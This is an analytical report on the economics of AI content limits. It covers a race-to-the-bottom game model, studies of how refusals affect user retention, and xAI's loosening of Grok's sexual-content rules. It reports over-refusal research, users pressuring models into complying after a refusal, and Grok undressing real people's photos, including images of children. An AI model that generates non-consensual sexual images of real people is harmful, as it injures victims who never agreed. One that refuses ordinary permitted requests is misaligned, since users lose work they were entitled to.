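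The result depends heavily on what loosening costs the developer itself. With everything else in the example unchanged:

| Cost of loosening to each developer that does it | What happens |
|---|---|
| Under $3 million | Both loosen, and both earn more than if both were strict |
| $3 million to $5 million | Both loosen, and both earn less than if both were strict |
| $5 million to $8 million | One loosens and the other stays strict |
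| Over $8 million | Neither loosens |

In the second row, both developers would welcome a rule that bound them equally. In the first row, they would lobby against such a rule, and a voluntary agreement would be useless because neither wants one. The third row resembles Suleyman's forecast, in which Microsoft stays out and other companies build erotic chatbots. People who believe restraint pays think most developers are in the last row.

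A legal penalty can move developers down the table even if it is smaller than the harm. Starting from a cost of $4 million, an expected penalty of slightly more than $4 million a year is enough to stop both developers from loosening their limits, even though outsiders suffer $20 million in harm. But victims often can't find out who made a picture or afford to sue. If the developer had only a one in ten chance of paying in any year, the penalty would have to exceed $40 million.

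The law also has to regulate the right company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a regulator, a company that makes a general-purpose AI model and a business that adapts it for a particular use. If the regulator sets a minimum safety level only for the business, the model's maker can spend less on safety and leave the business to make up the difference. In one worked case with three areas of use, this left two of them less safe than with no regulation. Regulating only the model's maker improved safety slightly in all three. A law aimed only at nudify apps could have the same weakness if it doesn't cover the models they are built on.

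### What the game assumes

The most doubtful assumption is that ordinary customers move towards the looser developer. If scandal instead drives $4 million of ordinary business to the strict one, a developer that loosens alone earns $8 million (10 + 6 − 4 − 4), while its strict rival earns $14 million. If both loosen, they still earn $9 million each, and either could earn $14 million by returning to strict limits. Staying strict is now the better choice whatever the rival does. People who disagree about whether restraint is profitable can therefore agree on the whole structure of the game and differ only over which way customers move.

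The game also has only one setting for how loose a developer's restrictions are. A developer that could sell erotic fiction to adults while reliably blocking pictures of real people might earn new revenue without the harm. The table omits the value users get from the material beyond what they pay for it.

Finally, A and B choose only once, whereas real developers can watch each other and respond. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which people playing competing developers based their choices partly on what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. The second finding fits xAI, which launched Grok a year after ChatGPT appeared. It fits OpenAI less well, because OpenAI already had the most popular chatbot when it planned its erotic mode.

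*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a similar race game in which an unsafe move advances a company 1.5 steps and a safe move advances it 1, but each unsafe move raises that company's own risk of a setback. Players therefore have a selfish reason to be careful. A developer has less of one when its model harms strangers, so these experiments may understate the temptation to loosen limits on faked nudes.

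A race to the bottom is not inevitable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which discusses AI competition more generally, points out that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can all change the outcome.

### Serving business and consumers separately

Advocates of looser limits rightly argue that business customers' demand for restraint is weak evidence of what a consumer app should allow. A bank needs only its own chatbot to be strict, so the developer can sell it a locked-down version and offer adults something looser. Civitai did this when it opened Civitai Green, and Anthropic already agrees on different limits with some governments.

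The two products still share an owner, so a lawsuit over the consumer app takes money from the whole company, and an investor can't invest in the strict product alone. Scandal can even spread between companies. According to Axios, the illegal images that Grok generated alarmed investors in OpenAI.

So the reply works better for some kinds of content than others. A bank probably won't care that its supplier also sells erotic stories to adults through another app, but may well care if that supplier is in the news for sexual images of children.

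### Who checks the payment firms

The other reply is that app stores and payment firms are bad judges of what to suppress, and that nobody elected them either. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* calls payment processors "the ultimate arbiter" of what people can easily find online. A second image site, Tensor.Art, had just restricted pornography and depictions of celebrities under the same pressure. Creators who lose their income this way usually get no hearing and may never learn which rule they broke.

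The firms' choices about what to restrict also match harm poorly. In its first round of changes, Civitai banned pictures of hypnosis and diapers even when the people in them were fictional. It still allowed models made to depict real people, though it made them harder to find and stopped paying their creators. Civitai would have started with those models if it had been trying to protect victims.

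Lawful adult work has suffered too. 404 Media's *Massive Creator Platform Fansly Bans Furries* reports that the subscription site Fansly effectively banned furries, people who dress up or role-play as human-like animals. Fansly blamed its payment processors, which had classed some furry material as simulated bestiality. 404 Media's *Stripe Cuts Off Platform Used by Dominatrixes* reports that Stripe had earlier cut off Wishtender, a gift site popular with sex workers, while AI porn sites that also broke Stripe's rules kept using its service. The American Civil Liberties Union has asked the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate Mastercard over its treatment of sex workers.

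Payment firms are under some official scrutiny. As Ding and colleagues note, the association of US state attorneys general has written to them about AI-generated intimate images. But such a letter is not a law, and a customer dropped because of it can't appeal as they could against a court order. People who object to this usually want legislatures to say what is illegal and courts to decide who broke the law, and many supporters of limits want the same.

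### Five disputed questions

Most of the remaining disagreement, among supporters of limits as well as between them and their critics, comes down to five questions:

1. Do refusals lose users? Critics of strict limits believe that annoyed users leave. But people may complain about refusals and stay, and some parents and employers may prefer the stricter product.
2. Has loosening paid after costs? A surge in downloads proves little if fines, lawsuits and lost customers later use up the money.
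3. How large is the harm, and who bears it? An adult who regrets an erotic chat took a risk with his own life, which a schoolgirl in a faked nude never agreed to do. The number of such victims matters, and so does how many would have been safe if one popular product had refused.
4. Can more precise controls separate wanted from harmful output? If so, developers could give adults most of what they ask for and still protect everyone else, and much of the conflict would disappear.
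5. Can law change the sum? A penalty has to be large and likely enough to outweigh what a developer gains by loosening. It must also fall on a company that can fix the problem, without frightening developers into refusing lawful material.

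## How much refusals cost a developer in users

Developers could check their own records to see whether users who get refusals cancel more often than users who don't. Those records are private, so outside researchers have relied on votes, old chat logs and surveys. Their results leave little doubt that people dislike refusals, but are much weaker evidence of how many leave because of them.

### Votes against refusals

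Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, is a website where a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these comparisons. He labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a classifier, which was 88% accurate on answers it had not seen. The labels distinguish refusals on ethical grounds from technical ones, such as a model replying that it can't look up today's gold price.

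| Type of answer | Share of all answers | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with an ethical warning | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |

When the other model gave an ordinary answer, voters preferred an ethical refusal only 4% of the time, a technical refusal 13% of the time, and an answer with an ethical warning 27% of the time. This suggests that voters minded a warning less than a refusal. Answers with warnings did well overall partly because some were compared with refusals.

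The subject of the request made some difference to how often refusals won. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 30% of the prompts that drew ethical refusals, and the rest included light-hearted jokes and cheating in video games. Refusals won 11% of the time on flagged prompts and 7% on the others. They did best on hate speech (17%) and illegal activity (15%), though even on illegal activity they lost more than twice as often as they won. On sexual prompts they won 5% of the time, but that is only about two wins in 42 refusals.

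Longer refusals also did better, with a win rate about 9 percentage points higher for each standard deviation increase in length. A similar increase in how closely the refusal matched the prompt's subject was associated with a 1.6-point higher win rate. Pasch takes length as a rough sign that the model explained itself or offered an alternative, but he did not measure explanations directly, and voters on such sites tend to favour long answers anyway.

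These penalties are large, but refusals are rare. After controlling for the competing models and the length of their answers, Pasch estimates that an ethical refusal lowers win rate by about 37 points. A model that refused 2.7% of prompts would therefore lose about 1 point overall. Other qualities can easily outweigh that. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) studied votes on the same site from 2024 and 2025 and found that people preferred models that were newer, were larger or scored well on ability tests. Tone, readability and formatting also mattered. But the 2.7% is an average, and someone who writes crime fiction probably meets refusals much more often than someone who wants help with a spreadsheet.

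Refusals also look worse on the voting site than they would in an ordinary app. A voter sees the refusal next to another model's answer and can reject it with one click, while a ChatGPT user sees only the refusal and has to decide whether looking elsewhere is worth the trouble. Some of the votes also come from people who wanted something harmful.

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 Americans to imagine making a series of requests, each for a harmless or malicious purpose. They then showed participants a prepared reply and asked how willing they would be to use the chatbot again. Flat refusals lowered that willingness most, by more than twice as much as vague partial answers. Participants preferred a full answer even when playing someone malicious, and they reacted worse to a refusal in that role than in an innocent one.

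Participants were role-playing, and Zheng and colleagues could not confirm that they stayed in character. But if real users react similarly, some of the dissatisfaction developers see comes from people they were right to refuse. A developer that simply counted unhappy users would treat those complaints as a reason to loosen its restrictions.

### A natural experiment in chat logs

Votes and ratings record what people think of a refusal. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured what they did next, using logs of real conversations.

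Comparing users who met a refusal with users who got an answer overstates the effect of refusals, because people who make risky requests are less likely to continue a conversation whatever the model replies. With an early open model called Koala, users were 21 percentage points less likely to send another message after a refusal than after an answer. Once Kireyev adjusted for what they had asked, the gap shrank to 3 points.

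To make that adjustment, he relied on chatbots choosing their words partly at random, so that the same model can refuse a request on one occasion and fulfil it on another. Ten conversations in the GPT-4 Turbo logs contain an identical request for an episode of a series based on the film *Encanto* in which one character hypnotises another to act like a dog. The model refused nine times and complied once. Chance largely determined which conversation got the episode, much as it would in a randomised experiment.

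The method has six steps:

1. Take conversations in English from two free chat websites that published their logs, and keep those whose first message OpenAI's moderation tool rates as at least slightly risky.
2. Have another AI model judge whether the first reply was a refusal.
3. Record whether the user sent another message.
4. Convert each opening message into a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar requests have similar numbers, and add its risk score.
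5. Use these numbers to predict how likely each refused user would have been to continue if the model had answered.
6. Subtract that prediction from what the user actually did, correct for errors by checking the predictions against similar requests that the model did answer, and average the result over the refused conversations.

The result is the average effect of a refusal on whether the user continues, across conversations in which the model refused, or E[Y₁ − Y₀ | refusal]. Y₁ is 1 if the user continues after the refusal and 0 otherwise, and Y₀ is 1 if the user would have continued after an answer and 0 otherwise.

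In one of the nine refused *Encanto* conversations, the user left. The predicted chance of another message if the model had complied was 29%, so the conversation counts as a loss of 0.29. In the conversation where the model wrote the episode, the user also left, despite a predicted 37% chance of continuing. That suggests the predictions were too high for this prompt, so the method corrects for this by reducing the estimated loss. Over all 36,410 conversations in that set, the estimated effect of a refusal was a drop of 13.4 points.

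Kireyev applied the method to 15 models in 19 combinations of model and log, of which 13 had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven, a refusal clearly reduced the chance of another message, by between 2.9 and 17.4 points. The other six showed no clear effect. Nine of the 13 combinations come from WildChat, a free site that offered OpenAI's models:

| Model | Period of the logs | Change in the chance of another message, in points | 95% confidence interval |
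|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | April–June 2023 | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | June 2023–February 2024 | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | November 2023–March 2024 | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | January–May 2024 | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o, general sample | August–October 2024 | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| GPT-4o, sample of risky requests | August–November 2024 | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
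| GPT-4o mini, general sample | August 2024–April 2025 | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4o mini, sample of risky requests | August 2024–April 2025 | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | April–July 2025 | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |

The other four were open models on a demonstration site in 2023. Two versions of Vicuna showed clear losses of 7.1 and 11.9 points, while Koala and a LLaMA model without chat training showed no clear loss.

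The table doesn't establish that users have stopped minding refusals, because the intervals for the three GPT-4 versions overlap a good deal and the users changed along with the models. GPT-4o lost 7.6 points in one sample and 2.9 in another over roughly the same months, so the loss depends partly on who the users are. The figure for GPT-4.1 mini comes from only about 1,000 internet addresses, and those that appear more than once account for 96% of the conversations. Still, it is the most recent estimate and one of the most precise, and it is close to zero. All of these models are old by now, and 17 points would be a poor estimate of the loss for a current model.

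Users who send another message after a refusal aren't always satisfied. Among those who wrote something, 58% repeated or rephrased the request and another 20% tried to trick or pressure the model into complying. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo logs, 41% of the messages after a refusal were blank. A blank message made the model try again, and it often produced what it had just refused. The apparent gain of 8.2 points for that model therefore reflects users' persistence rather than their satisfaction. Kireyev concludes that his estimates understate how many satisfied users developers lose when a model refuses.

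They could also overstate the lasting damage, because someone who abandons a conversation may open a new one the next day. About 93% of the GPT-4 Turbo conversations came from internet addresses that appeared more than once in that set. The users were mostly enthusiasts and testers, and the sites were free, so no one had a subscription to cancel.

The method also works worst for the strictest models. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, refused 68% of risky requests so predictably that there were few comparable answers, so Kireyev left it out of the main results. Early Claude models had too little data to include. The 13 good estimates therefore provide little evidence about the developers with the most reason to worry about refusals.

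### Leaving risky requests to weaker models

When a model refuses a request, its developer can lose the user to a competitor. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) uses votes from LMArena to estimate how this affects the market. In the paper's model, people choose whether to make a safe or a risky request and which AI model to use, weighing the quality of the answer against the chance of a refusal. The leading proprietary models give better answers and have larger market shares, but they refuse more, so weaker open models can compete for risky requests. Requiring every model to follow the same moderation rules could concentrate the market further among proprietary developers. The London School of Economics' repository carries only the abstract, which gives no figures for these effects.

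Suppose, as an invented example, that 90 of every 100 requests are harmless and 10 are risky. The market leader refuses risky requests, while a weaker open model answers them. When both will answer, people choose the leader 80% of the time. The leader then gets 72 of the harmless requests, and the open model gets the other 18 plus all 10 risky ones, or 28 in total. Now suppose a rule makes both models refuse risky requests, and users replace those requests with harmless ones. The leader's share rises from 72% to 80%. The sum of the squared percentage shares, a common measure of market concentration, rises from 5,968 to 6,800.

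The shares would be the same if both models answered everything, because quality alone would again decide. The open model therefore depends on the two policies being different, and it loses out under any common rule, strict or loose. If the leader loosened its policy on its own, it could win 8 of the 10 risky requests. That gain is real but limited by the number of such requests.

This complicates the case for a rule that binds every developer equally, because such a rule could take away the main thing smaller rivals offer. The concern is greatest for broad rules about what a chatbot may discuss, while a narrow ban on undressing real people in photographs would do very little harm to an honest competitor. Real customers, unlike voters on LMArena, are also influenced by prices, apps and habits, which probably keep many of them with their current chatbot.

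### What users tell surveys

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed 388 people in late 2025, mostly through Reddit and professional networks. Participants rated how much each of nine factors had influenced their choice of assistant. For Grok, the top factor was "censorship/content policy alignment", averaging 3.69 out of 5, higher than for any other assistant. This fits xAI's marketing, but only 26 people rated Grok, so the margin of error is about half a point either way. The wording is also ambiguous, since someone could choose an assistant for its strict policy.

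Grok's users rated their satisfaction with it at 3.50 out of 5, compared with about 3.8 for ChatGPT and Claude. Of the 27 Grok users who reported their plan, 21 used the free version.

Survey respondents also named the most frustrating limitation of AI chatbots. Of 170 responses, 38 were about made-up facts and 26 (15.3%) were about censorship, a category that included refusals and blocked creative work. The researchers sorted the responses themselves without an independent check. Complaints about censorship were mainly about ChatGPT and Claude, but both had among the highest satisfaction scores, so many people apparently complain about refusals and still like the product.

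More than 80% of participants used at least two assistants. If one refuses a request, they may take that request to another and keep using the first for everything else. This limits the damage to the developer, but it also gives users a chance to discover that the other assistant is better.

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) has a larger and more representative sample. Zou, who works at Profound, surveyed 1,999 American adults who used AI assistants in June 2026 and weighted the results by age and education. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58%, Gemini for 25%, Claude for 7% and Grok for 1.8%. Yet among people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT for trust, 59% put Claude higher, as did 66% of those who ranked both Claude and Gemini. About 34% of Claude's users had a paid plan, compared with 32% of ChatGPT's and 21% of Grok's.

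Claude's developer, Anthropic, bans sexually explicit material for everyone, and the survey suggests that a strict developer can earn trust and attract paying customers. It can't show whether the strictness helped, or whether Claude with looser rules would have more than 7%. Zou discusses trust in terms of who will handle sensitive information responsibly, and reports no question about refusals or content rules. Claude's users also tend to be young and well paid, and it handles a third of coding tasks, where few people run into rules about erotica.

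Zou also found that participants choosing between hypothetical plans valued keeping human reviewers away from their conversations at $11.20 a month. OpenAI, for example, enforces its rules with human reviewers as well as classifiers. Such review could put off users who never see a refusal, though people often overstate what they would pay when the choice is hypothetical.

### From a shorter conversation to a cancelled subscription

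The worked example at the start valued a recovered answer at 1 cent, which assumes one lost $20 payment for every 2,000 wrong refusals. None of these studies measures how often wrong refusals lose payments. Kireyev's estimates come closest, but converting them to money also requires knowing how often a conversation that ends early leads to a cancellation. If a refusal cuts the chance of another message by 10 percentage points, 2,000 refusals end about 200 conversations early. If one in 200 of those leads someone to cancel a month's subscription, each refusal costs 1 cent. If one in 20 does, each refusal costs 10 cents, and the break-even cost of an added harmful output rises from about 21.5 cents to $2.15. If all those users come back the next day, refusals cost almost nothing.

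Kireyev cites a 2020 study of a banking chatbot, in which Li and colleagues tried to link a single bad exchange to users leaving for good. About 45% of the people who left for good did so after one failed exchange. The figure doesn't measure how many people had a failed exchange and stayed. The failures were also ordinary misunderstandings, which customers may resent either more or less than a refusal on ethical grounds.

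When a refusal ends a conversation early on a free service with advertising, the developer loses ad revenue the same day. Refusals may therefore matter more as advertising grows, even if no one cancels.

The evidence is good enough to conclude that users care about refusals, but far too weak to conclude that strict developers are losing many customers. The votes and chat logs cover text, not pictures. They also miss people who never sign up because they have heard that a chatbot is prudish, and parents and employers who choose one for that reason.

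A developer could learn much more by giving randomly chosen subscribers a looser refusal threshold and comparing their renewal rate with that of other subscribers a few months later. Kireyev points out that such a trial would mean deliberately answering risky requests, which is hard to justify when the answers could injure someone. A developer could largely avoid this problem by loosening the threshold only for requests that reviewers had already judged harmless, which would still show how many subscribers it loses to mistaken refusals.

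## What looser limits brought xAI's Grok in users, revenue and costs

No developer has published a trial of looser limits, and Grok is the nearest substitute. Its developer, xAI, loosened the limits on sexual content for all users during 2025, and xAI's new owner, SpaceX, had to disclose its accounts to investors in 2026. Those accounts combine xAI with the social network X, which xAI bought in March 2025, so Grok's own results are hard to isolate.

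### How xAI pursued popularity

Much of what outsiders know about xAI's decisions comes from *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a February 2026 Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. It drew on internal documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. After leaving his government post in May 2025, Musk was constantly at xAI's offices and sometimes slept there. Grok ranked dozens of places below ChatGPT among Apple's free apps. According to two people, Musk spent meeting after meeting promoting "user active seconds", a measure of the time people spent conversing with Grok. An evening of erotic role-play counts for far more on this measure than a spreadsheet question answered in ten seconds.

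xAI had begun preparing its staff a few weeks before Musk left government. It sent the team that helps train Grok a waiver asking them to accept exposure to sexual, violent and offensive material. Later it had interviewers ask job candidates whether they would be comfortable with explicit content. Reviewers had originally skipped sexual material so that Grok would not learn to produce it, but by the summer of 2025 xAI had changed that rule. Someone working on the image generator was told that labelling AI-made nudes was fine, and an employee on the audio side said the team regularly trained Grok on sexually explicit conversations. Loosening of this kind is harder to reverse than a change to a classifier's threshold, because the model has learned from the material.

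xAI used the system prompt too. Ani, the anime companion it released that summer, had instructions to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION", to be extremely jealous and to be "always a little horny". The instructions for another companion called for a connection that leaves users "breathless and wanting more right now". The Post found these lines in source code from Grok's website, which makes them better evidence of xAI's intentions than the memories of former staff. They also go well beyond permitting erotica. A developer can let adults have a sexual conversation without telling the character to get jealous when they stop.

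xAI's Imagine picture and video generator had a "Spicy" mode, and Grok's voice feature had an "Unhinged" one. Musk has said that, with adult settings on, Grok allows "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", much like an R-rated film, and refuses anything illegal. The autonomy argument supports roughly that limit, but xAI didn't keep to it. From the spring of 2025 onwards, the person who worked on the image generator often saw requests to "undress" someone, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time.

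Safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. X typically found child sexual abuse material by matching pictures against a database of known images, which would not contain a newly edited photograph. Staff who wanted to raise concerns had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact. In early December, three senior employees responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced that they were leaving. That month, xAI built its image editor into X for anyone with an account.

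xAI's own AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, compared with dozens at OpenAI and other rivals. Herald Business, summarising a report by The Information, puts the team at about six late in the year and says it has since shrunk. Saving money can hardly have been the reason for such a small team. If a safety researcher costs $1 million a year (an invented but generous figure), 30 more of them would have added less than 0.5% to what the AI business lost in 2025.

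### Signs of demand

Siddiqui and colleagues report that Grok climbed into the top ten of Apple's free apps in January 2026. They also cite data from the analytics firm Sensor Tower showing that its average daily downloads worldwide from 1 to 19 January were 72% higher than in the same period of December. Musk said that Grok was reaching number one in one country after another and that heavy use was slowing its replies. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, reported record engagement on X in early January.

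Users were flooding X with images of undressed women at the time, but Bier's claim covered the whole network, which would have been busy anyway because American forces seized Venezuela's president on 3 January. The download figure is more specific to Grok, but it includes both people who wanted the pictures and people who were curious after reading about the scandal, and it doesn't show how many kept the app.

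Better evidence that people use Grok for sexual material came in June 2026. Two recent xAI employees told The Information that well over half of Grok's traffic came from pornographic images and videos, adult role-play and similar activity (quoted in Gruber, 2026). Herald Business adds that even Grok's coding model received a significant share of requests for pornographic or nude images, apparently because it was cheaper than the general model. Users who chose the coding model for its lower price are unlikely to be very profitable customers.

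The employees' figure is an estimate, and it may refer to requests, minutes or computing time. It also describes a share of traffic, which can differ greatly from the share of users. If 5% of users each sent 20 times as many requests as each of the others, they would account for just over half of all requests. Grok's traffic could therefore be mostly sexual even if most of its users never ask for anything sexual.

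Grok had about 117 million monthly users in March 2026, according to Social Media Today's report on SpaceX's filing for its share offering. About 1.9 million people paid for Grok's own plans, and another 4.4 million paid for X's Premium plans. Herald Business reports from the same filing that xAI's models generated 10 billion images and 2 billion videos a month in the first quarter of 2026. That is about 85 images and 17 videos per monthly user, though heavy users probably made most of them and one request can produce several images.

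The count of 117 million uses a loose definition. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) defines a monthly user as someone with an account who has interacted with the product at least once in 30 days. Someone who tapped a Grok button on X once in March could therefore count the same as someone who talked to Ani every night. Only 1.6% of the 117 million paid for one of Grok's own plans.

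### The disputed $365 million

Press reports differ on how much these subscribers paid. Chowdhry's *SpaceX* gives $365 million as total 2025 revenue from Grok and X subscriptions, while Social Media Today gives it as the increase in that revenue over the year.

The $365 million is almost certainly an increase from 2024 to 2025, as Social Media Today reads it. TechCrunch's *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026) lists it among the items behind the rise in revenue between those years, alongside $88 million from data licensing and $116 million from advertising. X sold $1.8 billion of advertising in 2025, so the $116 million can only be the increase in advertising, and the $365 million in the same list should be an increase too.

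Subscriptions brought in at least $365 million, since the total can't be less than the increase. They brought in at most about $1.3 billion, which is what remains of the AI business's $3.2 billion in revenue after subtracting $1.8 billion from advertising and at least $88 million from data licensing. Grok's share of subscription revenue could be well under half, since more than twice as many people subscribed to X Premium, which many of them buy for reasons unrelated to AI.

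A similar calculation gives a rough upper limit on what xAI earned from each image or video. The AI business took in $818 million in the first quarter of 2026. If advertising continued at its 2025 pace, it supplied about $450 million of that, leaving $368 million. xAI's models made about 36 billion images and videos that quarter, so even if all the remaining revenue came from them, xAI earned only about 1 cent from each, the same as the value of a recovered answer in the worked example at the start. The real figure must be lower because the $368 million also includes data licensing and subscriptions from people who never made an image or video.

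### Where the AI business gets its money

Since then, the AI business has grown very quickly and become profitable, but not because of spicy pictures.

| Period | Revenue of SpaceX's AI business | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $3.2 billion | −$6.4 billion |
| January–March 2026 | $0.82 billion | −$2.5 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $2.56 billion | −$1.26 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $7.56 billion | +$0.43 billion |

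In 2025, xAI spent about $3 for every dollar it took in. Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing* reports its loss for the first quarter of 2026. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) notes that revenue that quarter was about a third less than Twitter alone had once made in a quarter.

The jump in second-quarter revenue came from renting out computers. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that new cloud agreements supplied $1.6 billion of the quarter's revenue. That leaves at most $960 million for everything else, including X's advertising, both kinds of subscription and Grok's sales to businesses. The whole AI business had revenue of about $740 million in the same quarter of 2025, so the part that includes Grok grew by no more than about 30%. Grok's share of that growth is unknown.

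The third-quarter figures are even less informative about Grok. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) attributes the AI revenue to computing leases, Grok and the purchase of the coding tool Cursor, but does not give the amount from each. *SpaceX遭两州起诉 AI业务1.7万亿估值面临考验* (CFi.CN, 2026) gives the AI unit's operating profit as $431 million and attributes it mainly to cloud infrastructure, AI software and acquisitions.

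The biggest tenant, Anthropic, is a much stricter developer and will pay $15 billion a year for computing capacity, according to SpaceX's filing. That is nearly five times the whole AI business's 2025 revenue. One unnamed customer accounted for 19.5% of all SpaceX's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* concludes that it was probably Anthropic. That share is about $1.5 billion, so Anthropic apparently paid SpaceX more that quarter than all of X's and Grok's customers combined.

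Cory Johnson, a market strategist quoted in Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026), said SpaceX had computers to rent because Grok had not impressed in a fiercely competitive market. If he is right, loose limits did not make up for a weaker product, at least among the customers who spend the most.

### What the loose modes have cost

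SpaceX warned investors that the "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes could lead to explicit content, exploitative imagery and a backlash from users or advertisers, but defended the modes as giving people more flexibility and control. It also warned that new laws could force it to "modify, restrict, or discontinue" less constrained modes, and that Apple or Google could remove its apps for breaking their content rules.

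Companies list every danger they can think of in these documents, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits. Satter, Wang and Dastin of Reuters noted that a company does not necessarily expect the risks it lists. But some of SpaceX's warnings describe events that had already happened. It acknowledged ongoing lawsuits and investigations over sexualised images, and said it had previously lost access to certain markets.

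The damage could also spread to SpaceX's other businesses. In August 2024, Brazil's Supreme Court froze the Brazilian financial assets of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, over alleged violations of the law by X, which SpaceX didn't own at the time. SpaceX told investors that something similar could happen again. Its connectivity business, which is mostly Starlink, took in $5.25 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, losing 1% of sales would cost about $210 million a year. A developer whose only product was a chatbot would have much less to lose in this way.

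The most concrete cost so far is the money SpaceX has set aside for lawsuits. WIRED's *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reported a reserve of $530 million as of December 2025, only part of which was for complaints about Grok. By August 2026 the reserve had fallen to $354 million, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (Swift, 2026) describes cases about privacy, patents and content moderation as well as Grok's sexualised deepfakes.

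A smaller reserve doesn't necessarily mean less legal trouble. It shrinks when a company pays a settlement, and it covers only probable losses that the company can reasonably estimate, so a new lawsuit with an uncertain outcome may add nothing to it for years. Oregon and Virginia sued over non-consensual images on X and Grok in late 2026, after SpaceX had published the $354 million figure.

Even so, complaints about Grok would have to account for more than two-thirds of the original $530 million reserve to cancel out the $365 million increase in revenue from X and Grok subscriptions in 2025. SpaceX hasn't published the split, but so large a share seems unlikely given the variety of other cases the reserve covers. Subscribers can also renew every year, while a settlement is paid once, unless the product keeps producing new victims.

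It's harder to show that looser limits cost X advertising revenue, which rose by $116 million to $1.8 billion in 2025, the year xAI loosened them. That was less than half of what Twitter earned from ads in 2022, but most of the decline came before Grok's sexual features. Advertisers may have been more troubled by the scandal that followed in January 2026, which the 2025 accounts don't cover.

Grok's early surge didn't last. Similarweb estimates that web traffic to Grok fell 22% from January to May 2026. SpaceX acknowledged periods of falling downloads and user activity, which it attributed to rivals' new models, its own update cycle and changes in users' habits.

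However, January was an unusual month to start from. If visits had jumped 30% that month, a 22% fall would only have returned them to roughly their December level. xAI also tightened some of its limits in January, so the decline could mean that looser limits had attracted users. It could also mean that the scandal did lasting damage, or it could fit SpaceX's simpler explanation that competitors released better models.

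### What a stricter Grok might have earned

xAI could put Grok in front of everyone who used X, an advantage few chatbots share. X and Grok together had about 550 million monthly users in March 2026, and about 21% of them used Grok's features. A stricter Grok offered on X would also have had tens of millions of users. But xAI entered the market late, and Grok might have seemed like just another chatbot without its reputation for saying what others wouldn't.

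Stricter limits might also have won xAI customers it doesn't have. SpaceX says it has a limited number of customers for its AI products compared with some competitors. TechCrunch reports that Anthropic expected revenue of $10.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than ten times the maximum X and Grok could have earned from their own customers in that quarter. Strictness alone can't explain the gap, because Anthropic sells largely to businesses and has stronger models, but the comparison shows that a developer can earn a lot from AI without selling pornography.

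As an invented example of what looser limits might be worth to xAI, suppose the average Grok subscriber pays $20 a month, and half of the 1.9 million subscribe for material that stricter chatbots refuse. Those subscribers would bring in $228 million a year. If xAI spent $100 million a year on the computing they used and $50 million on lawsuits and moderation, it would gain $78 million. Losing 1% of Starlink's sales would turn that gain into a loss.

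Whether looser limits made or lost xAI money overall, the amounts are small beside the rest of the business. The full $228 million is less than 4% of what the AI business lost in 2025, and those losses came mainly from the cost of building and running huge data centres. So neither the losses nor xAI's profit in late 2026 is good evidence of whether loosening the limits worked.

xAI may have better evidence in its own records. In January 2026 it limited Grok's image generation to paying accounts, and critics accused it of making money from abuse. Later that month, X announced that it would block pictures of real people in revealing clothing where such pictures were illegal, although the Post found that Americans could still make them in the Grok app. The number of people who subscribed after the first change would suggest how many were willing to pay for pictures. Cancellations after the second,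 in the countries where it applied, would suggest how many had been paying to undress real people.

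## Sexualised images made with Grok: scale, victims and measurement

In late December 2025, Musk announced an xAI feature that let X users alter any picture on the network with one click. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) dates the surge in the feature's use to 29 December. On 31 December Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini, and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body superimposed on it.

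In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, written for The New York Times, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report that Grok posted 311,762 images on X in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days that began with them, about 14 times as many. His posts can't explain all of that growth, because use of the feature had already surged. The Center counted 4.6 million images from 29 December to 8 January. Subtracting the 4.4 million leaves roughly 200,000 for the first two days, or about 100,000 a day, compared with nearly 500,000 a day afterwards.

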